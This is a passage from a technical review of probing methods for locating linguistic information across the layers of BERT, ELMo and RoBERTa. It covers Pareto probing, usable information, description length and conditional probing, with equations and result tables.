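An extreme preference for simple probes leads to absurd results. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) tested linear probes on BERT, on fastText (which gives each word the same vector in every context) and on one-hot codes, which contain only the word's identity. For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and the one-hot codes beat BERT at every level of probe complexity. In a layer comparison, the same preference would tend to favour the lowest layers, where word identity is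 easiest to read.

The opposite rule is to use the most accurate probe available, to find all the information. Some of the same researchers had argued earlier in 2020 that, under a weak assumption, BERT's vectors contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. A perfect probe that could use the vectors of the whole sentence would then do equally well at every layer, so its scores could not be used to assign the property to a layer.

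In edge probing, the probe has access only to the marked spans, so even a perfect probe would lack the surrounding context at layer 0. But it would probably make most of its gain as soon as attention had brought that context in, which would push every task's expected layer towards 1. The score would then show when the information becomes available, even if the model doesn't use it until many layers later.

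Pimentel and colleagues recommend reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. For linear probes, they trained 50 versions for each language, task and set of vectors, minimising

$$-\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid \mathbf{h}_i) + \lambda \sum_k \sigma_k(W)$$

The first term is the error in predicting the label $t_i$ from the vector $\mathbf{h}_i$. The second adds up the singular values of the probe's weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. A larger $\lambda$ makes the probe simpler. For MLPs, they measured complexity by how well an MLP of the same design could memorise training data with shuffled labels.

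They then kept only the probes on the Pareto frontier, those for which no other probe was both simpler and more accurate. The area under this frontier summarises the result in one number. On full dependency parsing in English, it was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. On easier tasks, the vectors were hard to tell apart. Looking words up in a dictionary built from the training data already gave 86% accuracy on English parts of speech.

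The experiments compared models rather than layers, but the method would work for layers too. If one layer's frontier lies above all the others, that layer is the peak at any probe capacity. If the frontiers of layers 5 and 9 cross, the peak depends on how complex the probe is allowed to be, which a single layer number doesn't show. Description length also combines accuracy and complexity, measuring the probe's complexity in bits.

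A more recent proposal is to let the model's own architecture set the capacity. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argue that a probe should look exactly like the component that would use the information. To measure how much syntax an attention head could extract, they trained a new head on the frozen vectors of each layer. The head gives a weight $w_{ij}$ to every pair of words, and the probability of a dependency tree $a$ is

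$$q(a) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j) \in a'} w_{ij}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible trees for the sentence. An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The probe extracted the most information at layer 7 of a multilingual BERT (28.0 bits), layer 9 of RoBERTa (25.5 bits) and layer 7 of ALBERT (27.7 bits). RoBERTa and ALBERT are relatives of BERT. A more restricted head, which had to use the same matrix for both words in a pair, extracted at most 23 bits, so even a small restriction can cause a probe to miss a good deal of information.

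With such a probe, "syntax peaks at layer 7" means that an attention head could extract more syntax from layer 7's vectors than from any other layer's. This is closer to a statement about the model than a linear probe's result is, but it concerns only what the model could do. When Pimentel and colleagues computed trees from BERT's actual attention weights, none of its heads came close to the correct syntax. Each head may compute only part of the syntax, which testing them one at a time would miss.

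### Partial reruns of the pipeline study

Nobody appears to have repeated the full range of tasks, from part of speech to coreference, with probes of different capacities. This matters most for the small gaps in the published order, such as the one between part of speech and constituents. Tenney and colleagues used the same probe architecture for every task, but the probes can still differ in strength, because a probe with little training data can learn less than the same probe with plenty.

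A few studies have partly tested whether probe strength changes the layer to which a property is assigned. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) used edge probing and the centre of gravity, but replaced the two-layer network with a linear one to make the probe more selective. It did not run the two-layer network for comparison. *MLPs Compass* (2024) varied probe capacity at each layer by inserting an extra MLP between BERT-base and the classifier, but its ten sentence tasks, taken from Jawahar and colleagues' study, don't include semantic roles or coreference.

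Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, removed parts of the model to find a subnetwork that could do the task, instead of adding a network on top. Their probe was more accurate than an MLP at any given level of complexity, and it learned less from models with random weights. It still found lower-level tasks in lower layers. This is good evidence that the general trend doesn't depend on a large probe, but not that each step of the pipeline order would stay the same with a different probe.

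Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, trained no probe. They blanked out each of 55,590 tokens in a collection of online reviews and passed the output of every layer of BERT-base directly to the model's output step, which normally receives only the last layer's output. They then checked whether the top prediction was the right word, and whether it had the right part of speech. The expected layer was 3.68 for part of speech and 5.22 for the exact word.

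This fits the idea that grammar comes before meaning, but the comparison isn't a clean test, because predicting the exact word is harder than predicting its part of speech. The kind of word also mattered more than the kind of match. For part of speech alone, the expected layer ranged from 1.80 for particles, such as the "to" in "to go", to 6.68 for proper nouns. Doing without a probe doesn't remove the capacity problem. Aoyama and Schneider point out that BERT's output step was trained to read only the last layer, so, like a weak probe, it may miss information that the lower layers hold in another form.

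## What do information-theoretic probes measure at each layer?

Because a layer's score depends on the probe, it would be useful to know how much information about a property each layer contains regardless of the probe. Information theory has a standard measure of this, but it doesn't distinguish between BERT's layers. Researchers therefore use narrower measures, which either count only the information that a limited probe can extract or combine the probe's errors with the difficulty of learning it.

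### Why information doesn't grow with depth

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the premise that probing is an attempt to estimate mutual information. For a label $T$ and a vector $R$, this is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R), \qquad H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to identify it. $H(T \mid R)$ is the average number still needed once the vector is known. In the English data, parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on a multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. The vectors therefore contain at least 3.38 bits about part of speech. The true figure may be higher, because an imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty. This is the reason for the rule of using the most accurate probe. On this view, extracting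 a property is the same as learning the task.

The next premise is the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information:

$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;c(R)) \quad \text{for any function } c$$

Let $\mathbf{R}^{(\ell)}$ stand for the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence $S$ at layer $\ell$. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below, so

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathbf{R}^{(0)}) \ge I(T;\mathbf{R}^{(1)}) \ge \dots \ge I(T;\mathbf{R}^{(L)})$$

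*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) had already made this point about neural networks in general, but reported that linear classifiers nevertheless worked better on deeper layers.

Pimentel and colleagues then assume that BERT never gives the same vector to tokens from two different sentences or positions. An exact coincidence is extremely unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. If the assumption holds, one could in principle recover the sentence from BERT's output. Recovering it is also a form of processing, which can't add information, so the output must contain at least as much information as the sentence. The first and last terms in the chain of inequalities are therefore equal, and every layer contains exactly the same information about every linguistic property.

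In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved a version of the uniqueness assumption for models that process text from left to right. With probability one, the last token's vector is different for every possible prompt, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts that shared a vector. The proof doesn't cover encoders such as BERT, though it makes the assumption more plausible for them too. A remaining weakness is that Pimentel and colleagues ignore the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

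### A single token's vector can gain information

The inequality applies to the whole sentence, but an edge probe has access only to the marked spans, and attention can add information to those spans from the rest of the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love", which is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". The vector for "love" can't encode the word's role until attention has added information from the other words.

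This exception is of limited use for layer scores. If the uniqueness assumption already holds at layer 1, each token's vector there identifies the whole sentence. The information in a token's vector would then rise once, between layers 0 and 1, and stay the same through the rest of the model. A perfect probe would therefore give part of speech and coreference the same expected layer, 1.

The size of that single rise would also depend only on how much information the sentence adds beyond the word itself, which is a property of the language, not of BERT. In the English data, knowing the word left an estimated 0.26 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech and 1.01 bits about its dependency label, and both figures are probably underestimates.

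By this argument, layer 7 cannot contain more syntax than layer 3, if "contain" refers to mutual information. Syntax could still be easier to extract at layer 7, and that claim is enough for most probing studies. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as an alternative and call for a rigorous definition of it.

Their own results show why a definition is necessary. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's context-free ones. Yet the estimates for BERT were lower in six of eleven languages, with the largest gap, 0.13 bits, in Turkish. When examples are limited, even a large probe measures only the information it has learned to extract, so a ranking of layers by probe score has the same limitation.

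### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limits of the probe into the definition of information. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted classifiers, such as all linear ones, and define

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

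Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, and $\inf$ gives the lowest average loss any classifier in the family can reach. The symbol $\varnothing$ means the classifier receives no vector and can use only the overall frequencies of the labels. The usable information, or V-information, is the loss without the vector minus the loss with it. V-information equals mutual information if the family includes every possible function.

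Computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decrypting the message makes that information usable without adding any Shannon information.

The same thing can happen between two layers. In the earlier example, a word's vector contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each 1 or −1, and the word is plural if they are equal. Suppose that this is the vector at layer 3 and that all four combinations are equally common. Layer 4 keeps both numbers and adds a third, $|a+b|$, which is 2 when $a$ and $b$ are equal and 0 when they differ.

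| Information about "plural" | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usable by a linear probe | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Usable by a probe with a hidden layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |

At layer 3, a linear probe does best by giving "plural" a probability of one half every time, which is no better than predicting without the vector. It could get three of the four combinations right, but its confident mistake on the fourth would add more bits to its loss than the other three saved. At layer 4, the property can be read from the third number alone. The property therefore first becomes usable at layer 4 for a linear probe, and at layer 3 or below for a probe with a hidden layer. The definition requires researchers to state which family of probes they mean, but it doesn't determine which answer is better.

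To estimate usable information, researchers train a probe from the family and measure its average log loss, in bits, on new examples. They then subtract this from the loss when predicting without the vectors. This is an ordinary probing experiment scored by log loss instead of accuracy. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error. The bound typically halves when the number of examples quadruples, and it is looser for more complex families.

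Pimentel and colleagues' 2022 attention-head probe measures usable information too. They treat the mutual information as identical at every layer, so the peaks they found reflect only differences in what an attention head can use. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) applies usable information to newer models, including the Llama series, to follow how information from the context changes across layers. Conditional probing uses the same measure to find what a layer adds to a baseline.

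### Bayesian mutual information

Usable information is defined by the best classifier in the family, which a probe might find only with unlimited data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure what a probe can extract after seeing a particular set $\mathbf{d}_N$ of $N$ examples:

$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) = H_\theta(T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, \mathbf{d}_N)$$

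Each term is the average negative log probability that the probe currently assigns to the true labels, the first without the vectors and the second with them. The difference is zero before training if the probe starts with the same predictions in both cases. As the training data grow, the difference approaches the usable information, or the mutual information if the probe family includes the true distribution.

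The measured information can be negative when the probe has little training data. When Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes to label dependencies with very few examples, the vectors from BERT and related models made the predictions worse than using label frequencies alone. These vectors are long, so the probes overfitted. fastText's vectors improved the predictions even with little data. The experiments compare models rather than layers, but the same measure could be used to plot a learning curve for each layer, and the best layer could change with the amount of training data.

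### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, reduce such a curve to one number. They imagine that Alice has a list of vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they treat all $K$ labels as equally likely, $n$ labels cost

$$L_{\text{uniform}} = n \log_2 K$$

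With 32 classes, each label costs 5 bits, so 10,000 labels cost 50,000 bits. If Alice and Bob share a trained probe that predicts the labels from the vectors, the cost falls to

$$L_p = -\sum_{i=1}^n \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Sending a label takes 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of one half, and no bits if the probe gives it a probability of 1. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it. Voita and Titov do this in two ways.

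The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}\big]$$

Alice and Bob agree in advance on $\alpha$, a distribution over the weights $\theta$, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, and the second is the number needed to send the labels, $L_p$, averaged over weights drawn from $\beta$. A weight that hardly matters can keep nearly its original distribution and takes almost no bits to send, while one that must have a precise value takes more. Training minimises the sum, and with Voita and Titov's method, it also removes units that the probe doesn't need.

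The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels with the uniform code. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, and $t_S = n$. Voita and Titov's first block contains 0.1% of the data, and their last block contains half. If a probe needs many examples to learn the task, the labels in the early blocks take many bits to encode.

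This is how two layers can allow the same accuracy and still have very different code lengths. Suppose that probes trained on all 10,000 labels are 95% accurate on new examples with either of two layers, A and B, but that learning is slower with B:

| Labels sent | Number | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 900 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
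| **Total bits** | | **5,000** | **14,000** |

Compression is the uniform cost divided by the code length, so it is 50,000/5,000 = 10 for A and 50,000/14,000 = 3.6 for B.

Code lengths can also differ because of how confident the probes are, independent of effort. A correct label takes 0.01 bits to encode if the probe gave it a probability of 0.99, but 0.74 bits at a probability of 0.6. Both predictions count equally towards accuracy, so part of any disagreement between accuracy and description length may come from the probes' confidence.

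Researchers still use description length. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), for example, uses the online code to measure how well models of word formation encode the features of speech sounds.

### ELMo's layers, scored both ways

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiments on ELMo, including the control task, which gives each word a random tag. They trained a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 950,028 labels. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

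| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Variational, real | Variational, random | Online, real | Online, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

The two upper layers are only 0.2 points apart in accuracy, but layer 2's code is about 20% longer than layer 1's with either method. Layer 1 is best by accuracy and by both code lengths. Layer 2 was best by selectivity, and it would also be best by a similar difference between code lengths, because the random tags need much longer codes at higher layers.

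At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet its code for the random tags is much longer. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is wrong here. That seems too harsh, since ELMo's layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Each word always gets the same random tag, while its real tag can change with the context, so the random tags are more predictable from these vectors. Their code is longer because the probe has to memorise them word by word. The variational probes show this directly, since at layer 1 training cut the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags but left 272 and 260 for the random ones.

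Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The table gives the lowest and highest results for the real tags.

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (thousand bits) | Online code (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5–93.7 | 159–163 | 163–173 |
| 1 | 97.5–97.8 | 82–85 | 87–96 |
| 2 | 97.0–97.3 | 99–103 | 107–116 |

Description length was more stable than accuracy for comparing real tags with random ones, but not for ranking layers. In eight of the ten settings, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for random tags than for real ones, whereas the code for the real tags was always shorter. But accuracy ranked the three layers in the same order in all ten settings, as did description length.

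Changing the random seed reversed the layers' ranking by accuracy. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%, and with another they scored 97.38% and 97.48%. The layers' code lengths stayed well apart over five seeds. Description length therefore separates these two layers more reliably, which is useful when the accuracies are this close, but it doesn't overturn their order.

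Voita and Titov then applied both codes to seven edge-probing tasks, with a version of ELMo trained on a different corpus.

| Task | Accuracy, layer 1 / 2 (%) | Variational code, layer 1 / 2 | Online code, layer 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 97.5 | 209 / 252 | 192 / 216 |
| Constituents | 86.4 / 85.1 | 603 / 719 | 570 / 680 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 / 92.8 | 80 / 94 | 74 / 82 |
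| Entities | 95.0 / 95.3 | 27 / 30 | 27 / 26 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 90.2 | 228 / 272 | 212 / 245 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 92.2 | 50.3 / 56.8 | 51 / 55 |
| Relations | 75.2 / 77.0 | 8.0 / 8.4 | 8.8 / 8.6 |

According to the paper, layer 2 is worse than layer 1 for all tasks. This holds for the variational code, but the online code slightly favours layer 2 for entities and relations, as accuracy does. Accuracy and the online code therefore peak at the same layer for all seven tasks, while the variational code peaks at a different layer for entities and relations. The margins for those two tasks are small, and two contextual layers are too few to test the pipeline order.

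The variational and online codes differ more for a network whose upper layers have random weights, like Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline. For semantic roles, the variational codelength falls from 411 thousand bits at layer 0 to 306 thousand at the random network's first layer and 228 thousand at the trained network's first layer. Random mixing of context therefore produces 57% of the trained layer's saving. With the online code, the corresponding lengths are 381, 365 and 212 thousand bits, so random mixing produces only 9% of the saving. Both codes are shortest at the trained layer, but the estimated share of its advantage that comes from training depends heavily on which code is used.

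### What a code length still depends on

All ten probe settings had at least one hidden layer, so the experiments don't show whether a linear probe would rank the layers the same way. In the example with the two numbers, a linear probe can't shorten the code at layer 3, while a probe with a hidden layer can shorten it a great deal. Description length includes a penalty for a probe's size or slow learning, but researchers still have to choose the probe family, the training method and, for the variational code, the prior distribution over weights. The choice made a large difference for the random tags, whose online code at layer 2 ranged from 696 to 1,016 thousand bits across the ten settings.

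The number of labels matters too. If a probe eventually learns the best classifier in its family, the cost of learning becomes negligible when spread over enough labels, and

$$\frac{L_{\text{online}}}{n} \to H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

With a lot of data, description length therefore ranks layers by their usable information, but with little data it mostly reflects how quickly a probe learns. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that the amount of data can change which layer scores best. With 461 labels, ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest code for part-of-speech tags, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 labels, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's. Layer 0 probably does better on the small set because it always gives a word the same vector, so a probe can learn the usual tags of common words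 from a few examples.

Whitney and colleagues suggest instead setting a target for the probe's average error and counting the labels needed to reach it. With their target, the probe needed 237,967 labels on layer 1 and 474,838 on layer 2, and it didn't reach the target on layer 0 with the available data. Collecting more data wouldn't change the counts for layers 1 and 2, and with only 461 labels the result is that there isn't enough data to judge. But the target is also a choice, and an easier one that the probe could also reach on layer 0 might change the order of the layers.

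Differences in dataset size between tasks are a particular problem for the pipeline order. Voita and Titov had 2,070,382 training labels for part of speech and 6,851 for relations. The smaller dataset puts more weight on early learning, so the two tasks could peak at different layers even if ELMo or BERT made both properties easiest to read at the same depth.

Compression also depends on the label set. Coreference has two labels, so the uniform code uses 1 bit per example, while semantic roles have 66 labels, so it needs about 6 bits. At ELMo's first layer, the online code gives a compression of 4.0 for coreference and 16.7 for semantic roles, even though it uses fewer bits per label for coreference (0.25 against 0.35). Uneven label frequencies also raise compression. If 90% of the examples in a two-label task have the same label, a code that ignores the vectors already achieves a compression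 of 2.1.

These effects cancel out in comparisons between layers on a single task, because the uniform code length is the same for every layer. They also cancel out in the depth score that Fayyaz and colleagues used to compare BERT with XLNet and ELECTRA. That score is a centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by each layer's share of the total compression.

Unlike the expected layer, this score counts what a probe can already do at layer 0, and a task that compresses equally well at every layer ends up in the middle of the model. With Voita and Titov's online-code results for ELMo, the centre is 1.03 for coreference and 1.21 for part of speech, the reverse of the pipeline order. Coreference scores lower mainly because its compression changes little between layers (3.4, 4.0 and 3.7), while part-of-speech compression more than doubles after layer 0.

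## What happens when layers are scored by what they add?

Accuracy and description length both reflect everything a probe can use in a layer, including what the word vectors at layer 0 already contained. Scoring each layer by what it adds may be a better way to find where a model computes a linguistic property.

### Giving the probe layer 0 as well

One way to score what a layer adds is to subtract the score of a probe on layer 0 from the score of a probe on that layer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call this baselined probing and point out that it can give badly misleading scores. Suppose a probe on layer 0 correctly labels the 90 of 100 words that have their most common part of speech, but not the other ten. If a higher layer contained only the labels of those ten, a probe on it might label 30 words correctly, counting lucky guesses. The subtraction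 gives −60, although the higher layer has exactly the information that layer 0 lacks.

Conditional probing gives the probe both layers. If $S$ is the probe's score, $\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}$ the word's vector at layer $\ell$, and the square brackets mean that two vectors are joined end to end, the two gains are

$$\text{baselined} = S(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}) - S(\mathbf{h}^{(0)})$$

$$\text{conditional} = S([\mathbf{h}^{(0)};\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}]) - S(\mathbf{h}^{(0)})$$

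In the example, a probe given both layers can label all 100 words, so the conditional gain is 10. Hewitt and colleagues score the probes by log loss in bits, so their conditional gain estimates the usable information a layer adds to layer 0. In theory the gain can't be negative, because the probe can always ignore the extra vector.

Subtracting the baselined gain from the conditional gain leaves

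$$S([\mathbf{h}^{(0)};\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}]) - S(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)})$$

This measures how much layer 0 still helps a probe that already uses layer $\ell$. It reflects the information that the model has discarded between layer 0 and layer $\ell$, or at least made harder for the probe to extract.

### Parts of speech stay readable in RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa-base, a variant of BERT with 12 layers above layer 0. The probes predicted coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, the label of the dependency link between each word and its head, named entities, and whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The table gives RoBERTa's gains in bits, calculated from the published losses.

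| Property | Baselined: peak layer | Gain at peak | Gain at layer 12 | Conditional: peak layer | Gain at peak | Gain at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 4 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 8 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 4 | 0.212 | 0.162 | 5, 8 and 9 | 0.220 | 0.213 |
| Dependency label | 4 | 0.841 | 0.722 | 4 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Entities | 4 to 6 | 0.224 | 0.200 | 5 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
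| Sentiment | 7 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 7 | 0.188 | 0.076 |

For the coarse tags, the baselined gain falls by 20% between its peak and the top layer, while the conditional gain falls by only 4%. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that part-of-speech information remains usable much deeper in the model than earlier studies suggested. The information that fades in higher layers is information that layer 0 already had. Adding layer 0 lowers the probe's loss by 0.004 bits at layer 1 and by 0.045 bits at layer 12. This fits Li and Subramani's later finding that linear probes get worse at identifying words in higher layers. The curves for the other properties change less. The curve for dependency labels is slightly flatter, and those for entities and sentiment are almost unchanged.

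Under conditional probing, part of speech peaks at layer 8, later than dependency labels and entities, but this is weak evidence against the pipeline order because the exact peak means very little. The conditional gain for the coarse tags stays between 0.224 and 0.227 bits from layer 3 to layer 11, and two probes that both had access only to layer 0 differed by 0.001 bits. The start of the curve is more informative. Layer 1 alone provides 85% of the largest gain for the coarse tags, 81% for dependency labels, 79% for entities and 3% for sentiment. So part-of-speech information still arrives at about the same layer under conditional probing, although it seems to last for a different number of layers.

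In ELMo, conditioning on layer 0 shrinks layer 1's lead over layer 2 from 0.04 bits to 0.02 for the coarse tags, from 0.04 to 0.01 for the fine ones, and from 0.18 to 0.13 for dependency labels. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that layer 1 led because it gave easier access to the words themselves, and for parts of speech that seems to explain at least half of the lead. But layer 1 still leads, whereas layer 2 had ranked first by selectivity.

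### Gains depend on how much there is to gain

The conditional gain is almost four times as large for dependency labels as for the coarse tags. That doesn't mean RoBERTa is better at dependencies, because layer 0 left 1.47 bits of uncertainty about the dependency label and only 0.34 bits about the tag. If the sentence fully determined every label, the possible gain would equal that remaining uncertainty, and RoBERTa's best layers would provide 60% of it for dependency labels and 68% for tags.

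*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses a small transformer trained to combine the results of several scientific studies to show how raw gains can mislead. When the studies became noisier, the conditional gain from the model's last layer fell from 0.58 to 0.31 of the variance in the target. The gain available from the full data, or "headroom", also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model provided about 95% of the headroom both times, so the drop in raw gain didn't mean its representation had got worse. Garg therefore divides the gain by the headroom. Within one task and dataset, the headroom is the same for every layer, so dividing by it can't change which layer ranks first. It matters when researchers compare the size of gains between tasks.

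### Comparing each layer with the one below

Most probing studies still locate syntax by the layers where probes score highest. The systematic review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) coded 56 studies this way and found that the middle layers were prominent, though researchers usually described syntax as stronger in those layers, not exclusive to them.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) argue in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* that the highest score may be the wrong measure for testing the pipeline order. In a hand-built pipeline, part-of-speech tagging happens at the step that adds the tags, however long later programs keep them. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore compare each layer with the one just below it as well as with layer 0.

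If $A(\ell)$ is a probe's accuracy with layer $\ell$ and $A(\ell,k)$ its accuracy with layers $\ell$ and $k$ joined together, their four metrics are:

| | Global: gain over layer 0 | Local: gain over the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| Baselined | $A(\ell) - A(0)$ | $A(\ell) - A(\ell-1)$ |
| Conditional | $A(\ell,0) - A(0)$ | $A(\ell,\ell-1) - A(\ell-1)$ |

The global conditional gain is Hewitt and colleagues' measure computed with accuracy instead of bits. The global baselined gain subtracts the same number from every layer's accuracy, so it always peaks at the same layer as ordinary accuracy.

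To compare tasks with different total gains, Kunz and Kuhlmann also calculate each layer's share. With $G(\ell)$ as the local conditional gain, the share is

$$E(\ell) = \frac{\max(0, G(\ell))}{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\max(0, G(k))}$$

They call this share emergent information. Negative gains count as zero, so the shares add up to one.

### Local gains and cumulative gains

The differential score that Tenney and colleagues used also measures what a layer adds, but it measures this relative to a mix of all the earlier layers, while the local gain measures it relative to the previous layer alone. The two scores differ when information becomes hard for a probe to read at one layer and then easy again at the next.

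Suppose a probe's accuracy is 70% at layer 0, 85% at layer 1 and 90% at layer 2, then falls to 86% at layer 3 and returns to 90% at layer 4. Suppose also that the words recovered at layer 4 are ones the probe had already got right at layer 2.

| Gain, in points | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Local, baselined | 15 | 5 | −4 | 4 |
| Local, conditional | 15 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

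A cumulative probe can still use layer 2, so layer 4 gives it no new information. A local probe at layer 4 can use only layers 3 and 4, so the same information counts as a gain a second time. Layer 4 gets a sixth of the total local gain as a result.

The local conditional gain can also be split into two parts:

$$G(\ell) = \big[A(\ell) - A(\ell-1)\big] + \big[A(\ell,\ell-1) - A(\ell)\big]$$

The first bracket is the ordinary change in accuracy, and the second is the information the previous layer had and the new one lacks. If a layer replaces some information with an equal amount of new information, its accuracy stays the same but its conditional gain is positive.

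Kunz and Kuhlmann found that conditioning on the previous layer made little difference. It changed the shares by 5.58 percentage points on average for part-of-speech tagging and 3.93 for the syntactic tasks, while the tasks within each pair differed by 16.93 and 11.14 points. The slope of an ordinary accuracy curve therefore gives most of the same information, though researchers had rarely interpreted it that way.

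### Two pairs of tasks

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested the metrics on seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish or Turkish. For each language, they took 1,000 sentences from a collection annotated with parts of speech and dependency trees. They trained a probe with one hidden layer of 64 units and averaged its accuracy over ten random seeds.

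The first pair of tasks divides words by whether they have their usual part of speech. If "walk" is usually a verb, for example, the noun in "a long walk" has an unusual tag. The probe predicts every word's tag, and Kunz and Kuhlmann score the two groups separately. They expected the unusual tags to emerge in deeper layers because those tags depend more on context.

In the second pair, the probe predicts how many words a given word's syntactic parent or grandparent is to its left or right. In "The concert caused a major stir", the parent of "major" is "stir", one word to the right, and its grandparent is "caused", two words to the left. Kunz and Kuhlmann left out distances of more than 15 words. They expected the grandparents to emerge in later layers than the parents, as earlier work on recurrent networks had found.

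The table shows the layer with the highest score, averaged over the seven models.

| Metric | Usual tags | Unusual tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global baselined (same peak as accuracy) | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Global conditional | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Local baselined | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Local conditional | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Both pairs are in the expected order when scored by accuracy. When scored by local gain, the first pair reverses and the second is practically tied. Local gain also places all four tasks in the lowest layers. Probes do best in the middle layers because useful information has accumulated there, but earlier layers added most of it. Kunz's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2024), describes the middle layers as largely preserving what the first layers contributed.

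The global conditional scores complicate Hewitt and colleagues' finding. Giving the probe layer 0 moves the average peak for usual tags from 3.6 to 7.3, but the peak for unusual tags only from 6.1 to 7.6. So the deeper peaks come mainly from the usual tags, which a probe can often work out from the word that layer 0 restores. In five of the seven models, accuracy then falls more steeply in the upper layers for unusual tags than for usual ones. RoBERTa's overall curve can still be nearly flat because few words have unusual tags, so a drop of a few points on them would barely affect the overall score. The steeper fall suggests that the upper layers don't preserve the most context-dependent information especially well.

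### Why the unusual tags gain first

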